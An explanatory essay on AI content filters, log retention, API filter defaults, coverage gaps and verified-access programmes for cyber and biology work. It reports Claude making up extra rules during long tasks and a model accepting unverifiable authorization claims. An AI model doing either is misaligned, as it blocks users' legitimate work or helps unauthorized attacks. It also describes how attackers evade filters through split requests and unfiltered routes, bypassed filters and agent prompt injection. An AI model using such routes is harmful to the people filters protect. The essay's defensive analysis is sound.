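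A secretly weakened answer can do a legitimate user more harm than a refusal. A researcher might build on bad code for weeks or publish a benchmark score that is too low. Users who don't know that a filter fired can't switch to another model or complain.

When a filter is hidden, the provider also learns less about the filter's mistakes. The Understanding AI article reports that on June 10, Fable 5 switched to a weaker model when asked "What is protein?" The next day, the same question got a normal answer. A hidden filter might have given a poor explanation of protein instead, leaving the user with nothing to report. Anthropic's claim that its hidden safeguards had very few false positives is therefore hard to check.

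Users remained distrustful after the policy ended. In November, they complained that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic executive, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He blamed some of the problems on excessive caution, saying that during a long task the model makes up extra rules and keeps following them when they are no longer useful. He may well be right, but Anthropic has secretly weakened answers before, which gives users more reason to doubt his explanation. Although the company expected that safeguard to affect very few requests, it gave people a reason to be suspicious of any bad answer.

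Providers should tell users when a filter has changed or withheld an answer. They can name the category without revealing the score or the words that raised it, so that attackers learn less about how to evade the filter.

### Appeals

A user who can see that a filter has blocked a response can also contest the block, though most remedies do not reverse it. Anthropic invites users to report mistakes through "Send feedback" and uses the reports to narrow its filters, which helps future users but doesn't answer the blocked question. Professionals whose work repeatedly triggers the filters can apply for verified access, although Anthropic's cybersecurity programme does not yet include Opus 5.5. For a single question, editing the message is usually quicker.

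Appeals matter much more after a suspension than after a blocked message, because rephrasing a question won't restore an account. The person deciding the appeal needs to see the text that led to the suspension, which the provider may not have kept.

### Why slow misuse needs stored logs

An attacker who splits a project into harmless-looking requests still leaves a pattern across them. Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers are three times as likely as other users to send a certain kind of request. One such request raises the probability that the account belongs to an attacker from 0.01% to 0.03%, which is no reason to block it. Ten of them multiply the odds by 3 ten times, or by about 59,000, which raises the probability to about 86%. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the requests as independent, which overstates the evidence, since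 an honest security researcher also asks many related questions.)

A filter that keeps no record of the requests it checks can never exceed 0.03%. The provider could store a running score for each account and delete the text, but then it couldn't recheck old traffic after discovering a new kind of attack, or notice that several accounts had sent parts of the same project. Requests made with a stolen password or API key may also look ordinary until someone compares them with the account's usual activity.

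This is why Anthropic began keeping data with Fable 5. Under the rules in its *Covered Models*, Anthropic stores prompts and answers for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless it needs them for a safety investigation or must keep them by law. The rules cover the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, but not Opus 5.5. According to Forrester, the policy overrode existing zero-retention agreements, though Anthropic does not train on the data and logs any access by its staff.

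OpenAI also keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default, but eligible customers can get an exemption. Anthropic had removed that option for its most capable models, which many regulated companies could not accept. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that they would have had to notify their own customers and rework contracts before letting Anthropic hold sensitive material. It also notes that Anthropic has not explained why it chose 30 days, when a patient attacker could spread the work over several months.

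### Leaving the logs with the customer

Both companies have since designed systems that look for patterns over time without giving their own staff access to the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing in August. The customer stores the content on its own infrastructure, and OpenAI's automated systems check related interactions together. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the system finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI can take enforcement action on that basis, and the customer can choose to share the content in order to appeal. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review because it must report such material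 by law.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement. The logs can stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's own keys, while Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Alerts go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. The service is free, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage.

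Both designs give customers control over where the logs are stored and which people can read them. The provider's software still processes the text, so neither design will satisfy a company that also objects to automated analysis.

### Customers who review their own alerts

When the customer is the victim, it is often the best reviewer of the flagged requests. If a thief uses a bank employee's credentials, the bank's security team can ask the employee about the requests. The team also knows whether the bank has authorized a penetration test, and its members are already cleared to read confidential material.

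The customer is a poor reviewer of alerts if it is misusing the model itself. A company developing malware would learn from the alerts what to disguise next time. Even an honest customer may neglect its alerts, since its security team has to check them all and many will be false. A thief with credentials from five companies might also cause only one weak alert at each, and no single customer would connect them. Anthropic describes monitoring across accounts but does not say whether this extends across different customers' logs. When Anthropic's staff do not review the alerts, the company also gets fewer confirmed cases from which to improve its filters.

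OpenAI's category and severity signal solves part of this problem by letting the company act against a customer that ignores an alert or caused it. Anthropic did not mention a similar signal in its announcement. The omission matters less for the large banks that helped design the system than it would for an unknown start-up, so Anthropic should be careful about who is eligible.

### What had been released by late November 2026

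Anthropic planned to begin rolling out Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in the autumn. By late November, it had added Fable 5.2, released that month, to its Covered Models page, but still wrote there that the safeguards "will roll out in phases". Until they do, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. The live filters still check each request, but without stored text Anthropic can't search those customers' past traffic for the slow, distributed misuse that led it to require retention. Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse, but it is less likely to notice misuse without the stored text.

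OpenAI is further along. It had planned to start in September, and by late November its API documentation offered zero data retention with Private Safety Processing to customers who provide their own storage. The documentation includes no figures on how many customers use it or how much misuse it catches.

OpenAI's zero-retention promise also has exceptions. After written notice, the company can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for a given model. It may then keep that customer's content in encrypted logs that its staff read only if the law requires them to. It can instead keep flagged content and have people review it if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A hospital or law firm that chooses OpenAI to avoid retention should decide in advance how it would respond to such a notice.

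## Setting defaults for apps, APIs and cloud platforms

Someone who opens ChatGPT or Claude gets the filters the company chose for its own app and can change little about them. A developer with a standard API account has more choice. The provider enforces some filters on every request, lets the developer adjust others, and offers the rest as tools the developer can add. Each company divides its filters differently, so the homework app's protection depends a good deal on where its developer bought access to the model.

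### Filters that stay on

Enforced filters mostly cover illegal or very dangerous material. Google always blocks "core harms", such as content that endangers children, on its Gemini API, according to *Safety settings*. OpenAI runs extra checks on some biology and cybersecurity requests in ChatGPT, in its programming tool Codex and on the API, so moving from the app to the API does not avoid them. However, OpenAI notes that its cyber safeguards on the API differ from those in Codex. On Anthropic's API, developers can choose whether a flagged request falls back to an older model, but they can't turn the filter off.

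OpenAI also filters all prompts and pictures when a developer uses its image models. OpenAI's *Image generation* describes a setting with no "off" value, only "auto", the default, which limits some content that may be unsuitable for children, and "low", which is less restrictive. When the filter blocks a request, the developer may learn whether the prompt or the picture caused the block and the broad category, but not the score. OpenAI's sample code shows how to handle a block for harassment, using a request for a poster humiliating a coworker as the example, although for text OpenAI leaves it to the app to filter harassment.

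### Filters with adjustable thresholds

On the Gemini API, developers can set separate filter thresholds for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, all five filters are off unless the developer turns them on, because Google considers the models safe enough on their own for most uses.

In November 2025, Google's documentation still listed a stricter default, which blocked anything with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe. If a developer leaves a category unset, Google applies the model's default, so an app that relied on the old default could lose its filters when the developer upgraded to a newer model. Developers can avoid this by setting every category explicitly.

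Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, filters both prompts and answers by default. As of June 2026, it blocks hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm of medium or higher severity in both. It also checks prompts for jailbreaks and answers for copyrighted text and code. Customers can change the severity thresholds, but only those Microsoft approves can turn the harm filters off. In an undated notice, Microsoft says that only "managed customers" may apply for full control, and that customers cannot currently become one. If this still applies, a small developer can loosen Azure's harm filters but not remove them.

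The same setting name can mean opposite things on different platforms. On Azure, a threshold of "High" flags only the most severe content, which makes it the loosest setting short of off. On Amazon Bedrock, "high" is the strictest setting, so a developer who copies the word from one platform to the other gets the opposite effect. Microsoft's documentation also confusingly labels "Low" the least restrictive threshold, even though it has just explained that "Low" flags everything of low severity and above.

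Platforms also differ in what their thresholds measure. The Gemini API blocks content according to the *probability* that it is unsafe, whereas Azure's thresholds depend on its *severity*. Google gives the example of "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first may be more likely to be unsafe, but many people would consider the second worse. The cost rule for setting a threshold requires both quantities. Google Cloud, the company's platform for businesses, uses both by default and blocks content if either score reaches the threshold, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. The same model with a setting of the same name can therefore be stricter on Google Cloud than on the Gemini API.

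A single threshold per category can also be too crude to separate harmless text from harmful requests. Microsoft's definition of medium-severity violence includes historical references to the Holocaust that don't endorse it, so Azure's default could block a history essay in the homework app. The result may depend on the wording, because the definitions also treat violent terms in educational contexts as safe. The developer could raise the threshold to High, but the filter would then allow requests for instructions on how to attack someone, which are also medium severity.

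The strictest setting isn't always the safest either. Microsoft classes a person's account of their own self-harm, including an attempt to get professional help, as low severity. With a Low threshold, the homework app would block a distressed student's request for help.

### Tools the developer has to add

Amazon Bedrock's main filtering tool is a *guardrail*, which the customer creates and attaches to a model. *Creating AI Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock, Part 2* (Posey, 2025) describes content filters as an optional step in this process. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the filters classify prompts and answers by how confident the classifier is that they belong to each of six categories. The customer chooses each filter's strength.

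Turbot, which sells software for managing cloud settings, reports in *Control* that a guardrail created in AWS's console defaults to medium strength for five categories of harmful content and high strength for prompt attacks. These defaults don't apply to customers who never create a guardrail.

OpenAI's free moderation endpoint likewise leaves any blocking to the app. If the moderation check fails, OpenAI may return an error instead of a score, so the developer also has to decide whether to show an unchecked answer. For a children's app, holding the answer back would be safer. OpenAI also warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind the scores, so a threshold of 0.8 that works this year may need adjusting next year.

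The table compares these services. The dates are those of the documentation, and AWS's is undated.

| Service | As of | Default | Who can change it | What the developer cannot switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API, Gemini 2.5 and later | October 27, 2026 | Five adjustable filters, all off | Any developer | Blocks on core harms such as child endangerment |
| Azure OpenAI text models | June 5–6, 2026 | Four harm filters at medium severity, plus checks for jailbreaks and copyrighted material | Any customer can move the thresholds | The four harm filters, unless Microsoft approves |
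| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Undated; Posey's walkthrough is from April 2025 | No guardrail until the customer creates one | The customer | Nothing in the guardrail, but the model provider's own filters may apply |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | November 24, 2026 | Not in use until the developer adds it | The developer | Nothing, since it only returns scores |
| OpenAI image generation | September 21, 2026 | "auto" | Any developer can choose "low" | Filtering of all prompts and images |
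| OpenAI safety checks on GPT-5 | November 23, 2026 | On | OpenAI, which offers some life-science customers a less restricted version | The checks themselves |

The image setting had not changed when OpenAI updated its API reference after October 23.

### Why API defaults are often looser

The provider of a consumer app has to choose filters that suit everyone who might open it, including teenagers and people in distress. A developer building on an API or cloud platform usually knows more about who will use the product and what content it needs. Google gives the example of a video game, whose dialogue may need content that the filter would rate as dangerous. The developer can also judge better than the provider how many users are likely to misuse the product and how much a false positive would bother the rest.

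The developer has also signed a contract. Microsoft, for example, makes customers responsible for ensuring that their applications comply with its Code of Conduct. The contract gives the provider grounds to close an account, but it doesn't block a harmful answer and won't deter an attacker who registers under a false name.

Developers may also run their own filters, and two filters can produce more false positives than one. If the provider's filter and the developer's each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, and never the same ones, together they flag 2%. But this justifies a loose default only if developers add filters, and the documentation doesn't include figures on how many do.

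Azure's default seems better for developers who never look at the settings. Users complain when a filter is too strict, and the developer can then loosen it, but a developer may not notice that a filter is off until a user sees something harmful. Google's default is easier to defend for experienced developers, provided that the model reliably refuses harmful requests by itself.

Azure's defaults show that API filters aren't always looser than those in apps. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one developer complained that the image API rejected a prompt even on the "low" setting, while ChatGPT always accepted it. The developer had asked for six images and received only an error. This is a single complaint, and the developer acknowledged that the cause might have been bad images from the model rather than a stricter filter.

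### Who is responsible for what

Each party can fix only the parts it controls, whatever the law requires of it. The provider controls the model's training and the enforced filters. The cloud platform controls the default settings and may also look for abuse across a customer's traffic. Microsoft did this on Azure in June 2025, in addition to filtering. Google and OpenAI fill both roles when they sell their own models directly.

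The developer controls the adjustable settings, the tools the model can use and who gets an account. When OpenAI blocks an end user's safety identifier, for example, it relies on the developer to stop that person from opening a new account. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI suggests sending a session ID, which is weaker protection if the visitor can start a new session. The identifiers also don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so a developer who adds image or voice features to a text app has to send them to those APIs too.

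Developers have more to do if the model can act on its own. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to check each proposed action against what the customer has authorized, and to stop the agent if this check is unavailable. OpenAI's own cyber safeguards don't replace this check.

Suppose the homework app's developer adds no filtering, and a student asks for a cruel poem about a classmate. On the Gemini API, the harassment filter is off by default, so the result depends on whether the model refuses. On Azure, the default filter would probably block the poem, because Microsoft's definition of medium severity includes insults and bullying. On Bedrock without a guardrail, the only protections are the model's training and any filter its provider enforces, and an open-weight model may have no such filter. On OpenAI's API, the app would show the poem if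 the model wrote it, because the app never requested a moderation score.

A request for help with a biological weapon would face more safeguards, because OpenAI's biology checks and Anthropic's filters on its most capable models would still run. Developers who add no safeguards of their own therefore rely on the provider to have anticipated the harm, and providers are more likely to have anticipated weapons than bullying between classmates.

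### How much traffic the filter covers

A filter can only stop requests that reach it. Suppose it stops 95% of the harmful requests it checks but runs on only 60% of traffic. If misuse is spread evenly, 600 of every 1,000 harmful requests reach the filter and it stops 570, or 57% of the total. Of the 430 that get through, 30 got past the filter and 400 never reached it.

The result depends on the share of *harmful* requests that reach the filter, which can be much lower than its share of all traffic:

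$$\text{share stopped} = 0.95 \times \text{share of harmful requests that reach the filter}$$

If attackers discover the unfiltered route and send 90% of their requests that way, the filter stops only 95 of the 1,000, or 9.5%. If everyone it blocks then tries again through the unfiltered route, it stops nobody. The developer may not notice, because the filter would still catch 95% of what it checks in tests, and the fall in blocked harmful requests from 570 to 95 could look like a drop in misuse.

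When coverage is this low, extending it usually helps more than improving the classifier. If misuse is spread evenly across traffic, raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would stop another 24 of every 1,000 misuse requests, while extending the filter from 60% to 70% of traffic would stop another 95.

The documentation describes several such gaps. Azure's filters don't apply to audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech, and filtering isn't available for some types of model in Microsoft's catalogue. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for the four harm categories in eight languages and warns that the quality may vary in others. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes a filter that is on automatically for language models but detects harmful content only in English. OpenAI's moderation endpoint can't check pictures for hate or harassment.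 If a user sends only a picture, it returns a score of 0 for those categories, so an app that treats the 0 as a clean result would let a hateful meme through.

Agents can create less obvious gaps. On Azure, an agent's guardrail completely replaces the guardrail of the model it uses, so a developer who checked only the model's settings would miss any gaps in the agent's. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail checks for violence in the user's request and the final answer, but not in what the agent sends to its tools or receives from them. If such an agent could send email, it could send someone a threat that never appeared in the final answer.

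Some gaps are more dangerous than others. Whisper can transcribe a request for weapons instructions but can't answer it, and if the app passes the transcript to a language model, that model's input filter can still check it. To find the gaps that matter, a developer can trace each route by which a harmful answer or action could reach someone and check that a filter covers it.

A filter enforced by the provider limits the damage from gaps in the developer's own filter. Suppose the provider's filter runs on all traffic and catches half of the harmful requests that the developer's filter misses or never sees. If misuse is spread evenly across routes, the two filters together stop 785 of 1,000 harmful requests. If every attacker uses the route that the developer left open, the provider's filter still stops 500. The provider's filter helps only if it covers the same harm as the developer's, so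 a biology filter, for example, would not stop harassment.

Providers can't rely on developers to add filters against the most serious harms, because an attacker can open an API account and leave every optional filter off. A filter meant to keep weapons instructions from attackers therefore has to run on every account unless the provider has checked who is using the account. A harassment filter can reasonably be optional, because its main purpose is to protect an app's users from content they don't want.

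## Giving verified users looser filters

A provider can relax a filter for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked while still enforcing it on the public. When Anthropic first put filters on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its report on the ASL-3 safeguards allowed exemptions for vetted customers whose legitimate work would otherwise trigger the biological-weapons filters. The company's scaling policy required other controls, such as vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and an incident response plan, to give equivalent assurance in those cases.

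By 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were running verified-access programmes with application forms, tiers and security rules. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes what happened when the company asked GPT-5.5 for a working demonstration of a known flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. For an ordinary user, either the filter stopped the request or the model offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a verified user, the same model wrote a vulnerable test server and a program that broke into it.

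OpenAI then asked the models to run the exploit against a live server. GPT-5.5 declined even for the verified user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for a smaller group of customers, built a tool for attacking live targets and tried it on the practice server. The prompt did not identify the live server's owner. OpenAI had learned something about the user through vetting, but not whether the user had permission to attack that server.

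### Getting into Daybreak

OpenAI now calls its cybersecurity programme Daybreak. *Daybreak Blue* is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. *Daybreak Red* also covers authorized attacks, including writing exploits and penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission).

Applicants describe their organization, the work they want to do and the account they will use. OpenAI says it considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Adults with an eligible paid plan can apply for Blue as individuals. Red is for businesses, with a few exceptions, and no purchase or contract guarantees approval.

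Individuals have to secure their accounts before OpenAI checks their identity. They turn on a setting that disables passwords and emailed or texted codes, and they register at least two other ways of signing in. One must be a physical FIDO2 key, a small device that proves to a website that its holder is present. The key's reply works only on the genuine site, so a thief can't reuse what a fake login page collects. OpenAI does not accept a software passkey instead, presumably because someone who took over the account that stores the passkey could copy it. Existing members had until October 1, 2026 to comply. Someone who loses every key and recovery code may never get the account back.

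Organizations follow a separate process. In May, OpenAI let them attest that their staff signed in through a phishing-resistant company system. Access to GPT-6 Cyber requires its own approval on top of Red, and some of the controls are stricter. If API requests to that model fail, OpenAI tells customers to check that their network address is on an approved list.

### Why approval changes nothing at first

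After approval, Daybreak stays off until an administrator enables it for particular employees or API projects. On newer models, users must also select it for each request. API developers do this with a parameter that selects Blue, Red or standard filters, and Codex users have a switch.

An API request that omits the parameter gets the standard filters on GPT-6.1 Terra and later models, whereas earlier models default to the highest tier available to the project. A developer who moves working code from an earlier model to Terra without adding the parameter will therefore bring back the blocks that approval was supposed to reduce.

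Requiring an administrator to enable looser filters for each account limits the damage from a stolen account. If a company has 5,000 employees and 20 of them do security work, a thief needs one of those 20 accounts to get the looser filters. The setting on each request protects less against theft, since a thief can change it as easily as the employee can. It mainly keeps ordinary work under the standard filters. That helps with agents, because a web page or email may contain hidden instructions that make an agent act against its owner's interests, and an agent that sorts email doesn't need to write exploits.

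Some restrictions remain after a user switches Daybreak on. In May, OpenAI said it still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and the exploitation of other people's systems for verified users. It also forbids customers from reselling Daybreak, building it into a product or using it to answer outsiders' requests. OpenAI has vetted the approved company but not its customers, who would all get the looser filters if a product forwarded their questions to Daybreak. A company that also serves customers through OpenAI's API has to keep Daybreak in separate, internal projects.

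### Which models loosen

The table shows OpenAI's settings as of late November 2026.

| Model | Daybreak off or not approved | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier general models | Standard filters | Looser | Looser |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard filters | Looser | Looser |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard filters | Standard | Looser |
| Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard filters | Standard | Looser |
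| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Only customers who already had it |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | All Red organizations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | With separate approval |

OpenAI does not explain why its newest general models have looser filters only for Red. It says it is working on extending Astra's looser filters to Blue, so the restriction looks like a precaution for new models. A more capable model can do more harm when a filter misses something, and Red customers have passed stronger checks. Until this changes, a security team on Blue has to choose between the newest model with standard filters and an older one with looser filters. Independent researchers have the same choice and can't apply for Red.

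Loosening a filter also doesn't change what the model itself refuses. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports how often OpenAI's models completed a set of sensitive requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard filters and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%.

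The 2.0% shows that for offensive work, OpenAI had to train a different model as well as relax its filters. It isn't a failure, because Blue was not meant for these tasks. OpenAI said that it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Infosecurity Magazine says Blue removes all system-level safeguards, but OpenAI says on its own page that most existing safeguards still apply. OpenAI's account is the better one for customers to plan around.

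### Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three access tiers, which replaced a single level on October 6, 2026. The programme now includes Opus 5.5, which it initially excluded.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, finding and confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
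| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations | 25 | None |

Every tier includes the Mythos models, Anthropic's most capable, with filters adjusted to the tier. An independent researcher can therefore get looser filters on Anthropic's best model, though not on OpenAI's. On the cheapest paid plan, the researcher has to buy extra credits to use Mythos.

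All three tiers prohibit denial-of-service attacks, extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. They also prohibit any request with stated malicious intent, a rule that will mostly catch careless attackers.

Anthropic asks for more evidence as the risk rises. For Red Team Access, a company with its own testers must document its security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A testing firm can instead provide one piece of outside evidence in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Anthropic prefers links to public registries over screenshots. Such evidence shows that the firm does this kind of work and is much harder to fake than a claim of authorization typed into a prompt, but it doesn't show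 that a particular test is legitimate.

The limits on users make sense because each account is another target for thieves. Suppose, for illustration, that each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. A team of 25 then has about a 2.5% chance of losing at least one account, a team of 75 about 7%, and a department of 1,000 about 63%. On Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit, and an organization that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it removes someone.

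Anthropic also restricts API keys, the strings of characters that programs use in place of a password. Anyone who copies a key can use it until it expires or the owner cancels it. Defense Access currently allows keys that expire within seven days, but will not allow any from December 15, 2026. The higher tiers already require customers to turn keys off in the console. Without keys, programs have to sign in with temporary credentials from the customer's own systems.

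Approved customers must accept data retention unless they have an exemption. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### Customers and cloud platforms

By default, Anthropic's approval covers only security work on the organization's own systems. A firm that wants to serve clients has to apply again for each service or product. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the firm's staff operate the model and clients receive only reviewed work. It also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI generally bans customer use and sends such firms to a separate partner programme. Applicants can see more clearly from Anthropic's rules what they could build.

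All three tiers are available through Anthropic's platforms on AWS and Google Cloud, Google's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry, once the customer has linked its cloud account. Access through Amazon Bedrock is more limited because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety alerts, which the programme normally requires. For now, Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers with a data-retention exemption. Others can't join, even if they are willing to let Anthropic keep and review their logs. Anthropic plans to open the programme to more Bedrock customers once its system of customer-held logs is ready.

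OpenAI also offers Daybreak on Bedrock, where the tier is part of the model's name. Customers select a Blue version of GPT-5.6 Sol for the Blue tier or GPT-5.6 Cyber for the Red tier.

### One model under two sets of filters

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic introduced the pair in June 2026, offering Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It did the same with versions 5.1 and 5.2.

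In Anthropic's tests of offensive ability, the filters on Fable 5.1 triggered consistently, and Claude Opus 4.8 handled the requests instead. Anthropic therefore concluded that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion holds only while the filters work, and Trajectory Labs' testers sometimes bypassed them.

Comparing the two versions gives a rough idea of how much the public filters interfere with general work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the newer pair scored 74.6% and 75.3% on a science test. Anthropic attributes the 0.7-point gap to tasks on which the filters intervened, but the gap is well within the margin of error the company gave for other models on the same test in September.

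Because Anthropic shares one model between the two groups, training it to refuse to write exploits would also stop Mythos customers from using it for that. The model has to be fairly willing to help, so Anthropic relies more on Fable's filters to stop the public. OpenAI can train its general models to refuse more and keep the permissive behaviour in its cyber models, but then it has to train and maintain those models separately.

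Mythos customers also rely more on the model's own judgement, because their access has less filtering. In Anthropic's automated tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5. That is awkward in a model for penetration testers, who may give it a target and simply say that the owner has agreed.

### Access for biologists

Biologists had to wait longer than security teams for looser filters. On August 27, Fable's filters still blocked biologists' professional work. That day, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the first participants had joined the company's Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos with filters adjusted for professional research. By late November, Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply.

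The programme relaxes only the life-science filters, and the cybersecurity programme relaxes only the cybersecurity ones. A drug company's security team with Defense Access would still be subject to the biology filters.

Anthropic's work on protein binders, molecules that attach to a chosen target in the body, shows how useful such access can be. Nearly half of the binders that Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets worked in outside laboratories, compared with a typical 10–15%. In a later test of binder design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. A looser filter on Opus 5.5 would therefore give protein designers most of the benefit they would get from Mythos.

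OpenAI has several access routes for verified users. The one described in its *Trusted access for biology research* covers its general models, and OpenAI asks organizations about themselves and their proposed work. GPT-Rosalind is a more specialized model for research such as protein analysis and medicinal chemistry. OpenAI launched it for selected enterprise customers in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that buying a subscription does not provide access. OpenAI selects applicants for public benefit and for strong governance and safety oversight.

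OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives certain institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, while still blocking help with weapons. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them and continues to monitor for abuse. It makes sense to check biosafety as well as identity, because a well-intentioned laboratory could still cause an outbreak through carelessness.

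Axios also reported that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI systems. If a model never learned the dangerous material, neither someone with a stolen account nor a verified scientist could get it from the model.

### The US government's part

The US government helps decide who gets the most capable models. Anthropic developed the Life Sciences Verification Program with the government, and the two review every application for Specialized Access together. Mythos 5 initially went to members of Project Glasswing, a private programme for cyberdefenders, under another arrangement with the government.

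Government agencies can also apply for Red Team Access for their own testers. Anthropic asks them for evidence about the team, but not for the proof of a security programme that it asks of companies. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, reports that OpenAI in May offered federal agencies early access to its life-science model. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes this as part of an effort to help trusted partners build defences against biological threats.

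### Stolen accounts, resale and insiders

The security rules protect against some kinds of account theft better than others. A hardware key protects against a fake login page, but not against malware on a computer where the employee has already signed in. Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a copied one, though a few hours may be enough. Since even one stolen account in 10,000 can be enough to make looser filters unjustified, a provider also needs to detect unusual changes in an account's activity.

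Keys and passwords do little to stop resale, because an approved user can hand them over voluntarily. Anthropic's photo ID and selfie checks make it harder to create fake applicants in bulk, which matters because Anthropic says competitors already use thousands of fake accounts to copy its models' abilities. But a criminal could still pay a real person to apply. Both companies prohibit sharing access, and Anthropic removes customers who use their access for products or services without permission. The threat of removal should deter an established security company more than someone with little to lose.

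There is also some sign that early access leaked. techyes' *Anthropic releases claude fable 5 mythos*, which carries reporting by The Verge, calls Project Glasswing "not entirely watertight". This passing remark doesn't show what happened or how often.

Identity checks don't catch insiders, because insiders give their real identities. Anthropic requires background checks for the two higher tiers and limits them to members of the team named in the application, which reduces the number of people who could misuse access. Monitoring still matters because a background check can't show what an employee will intend to do later.

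Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that customers should control what an agent can reach within their own systems, because a model's guardrails were never meant to do that job. A penetration tester's agent that can connect only to the machines named in the contract can't attack a stranger's server, even if the user asks it to. Restricting connections also deals with the missing permission in OpenAI's React example better than any identity check could, but it relies on the customer being honest, since a malicious customer would leave the connection open.

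### Who gets left out

Large companies can qualify more easily. They are more likely to have the security certificates, the paid bug bounty programme or the annual report that Anthropic accepts as evidence from companies with their own red teams. They can also spare someone to manage roles, workspaces and credentials.

Anthropic makes some allowance for smaller applicants. A testing firm without an accreditation can qualify with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. A firm with a recent CVE credit may not need any of these, so a new company could be considered on the basis of one discovery. A tester who works alone still can't apply for Red Team Access as an individual.

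Both companies also offer credits or free use. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organizations that improve open-source security. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive projects in public health. Credits help small groups that can't afford access, but these groups must still pass the vetting.

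Approval for Defense Access takes two days, which is faster than the several working days that the ./techtipsy author complained about, but still too slow for a company that applies after an attack has started. Goller credits Daybreak Blue with solving the problem that left responders at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, unable to use the best models during an attack. It solves this only for teams that obtain approval in advance, so a company that might need looser filters in an emergency has good reason to apply now.

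Foreign users face an additional risk because the US government can restrict access by nationality. The export controls in June applied to foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone only because it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately. A provider that had already collected users' passports could have cut off only foreign users and kept serving Americans.

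Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to certain US organizations, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to add international partners. Anthropic had earlier extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries. Eligible foreign applicants may still find it difficult to get Specialized Access. For example, the operator of another country's power grid might reasonably hesitate to describe the attacks it plans to run on its own grid in an application that the US government helps review.

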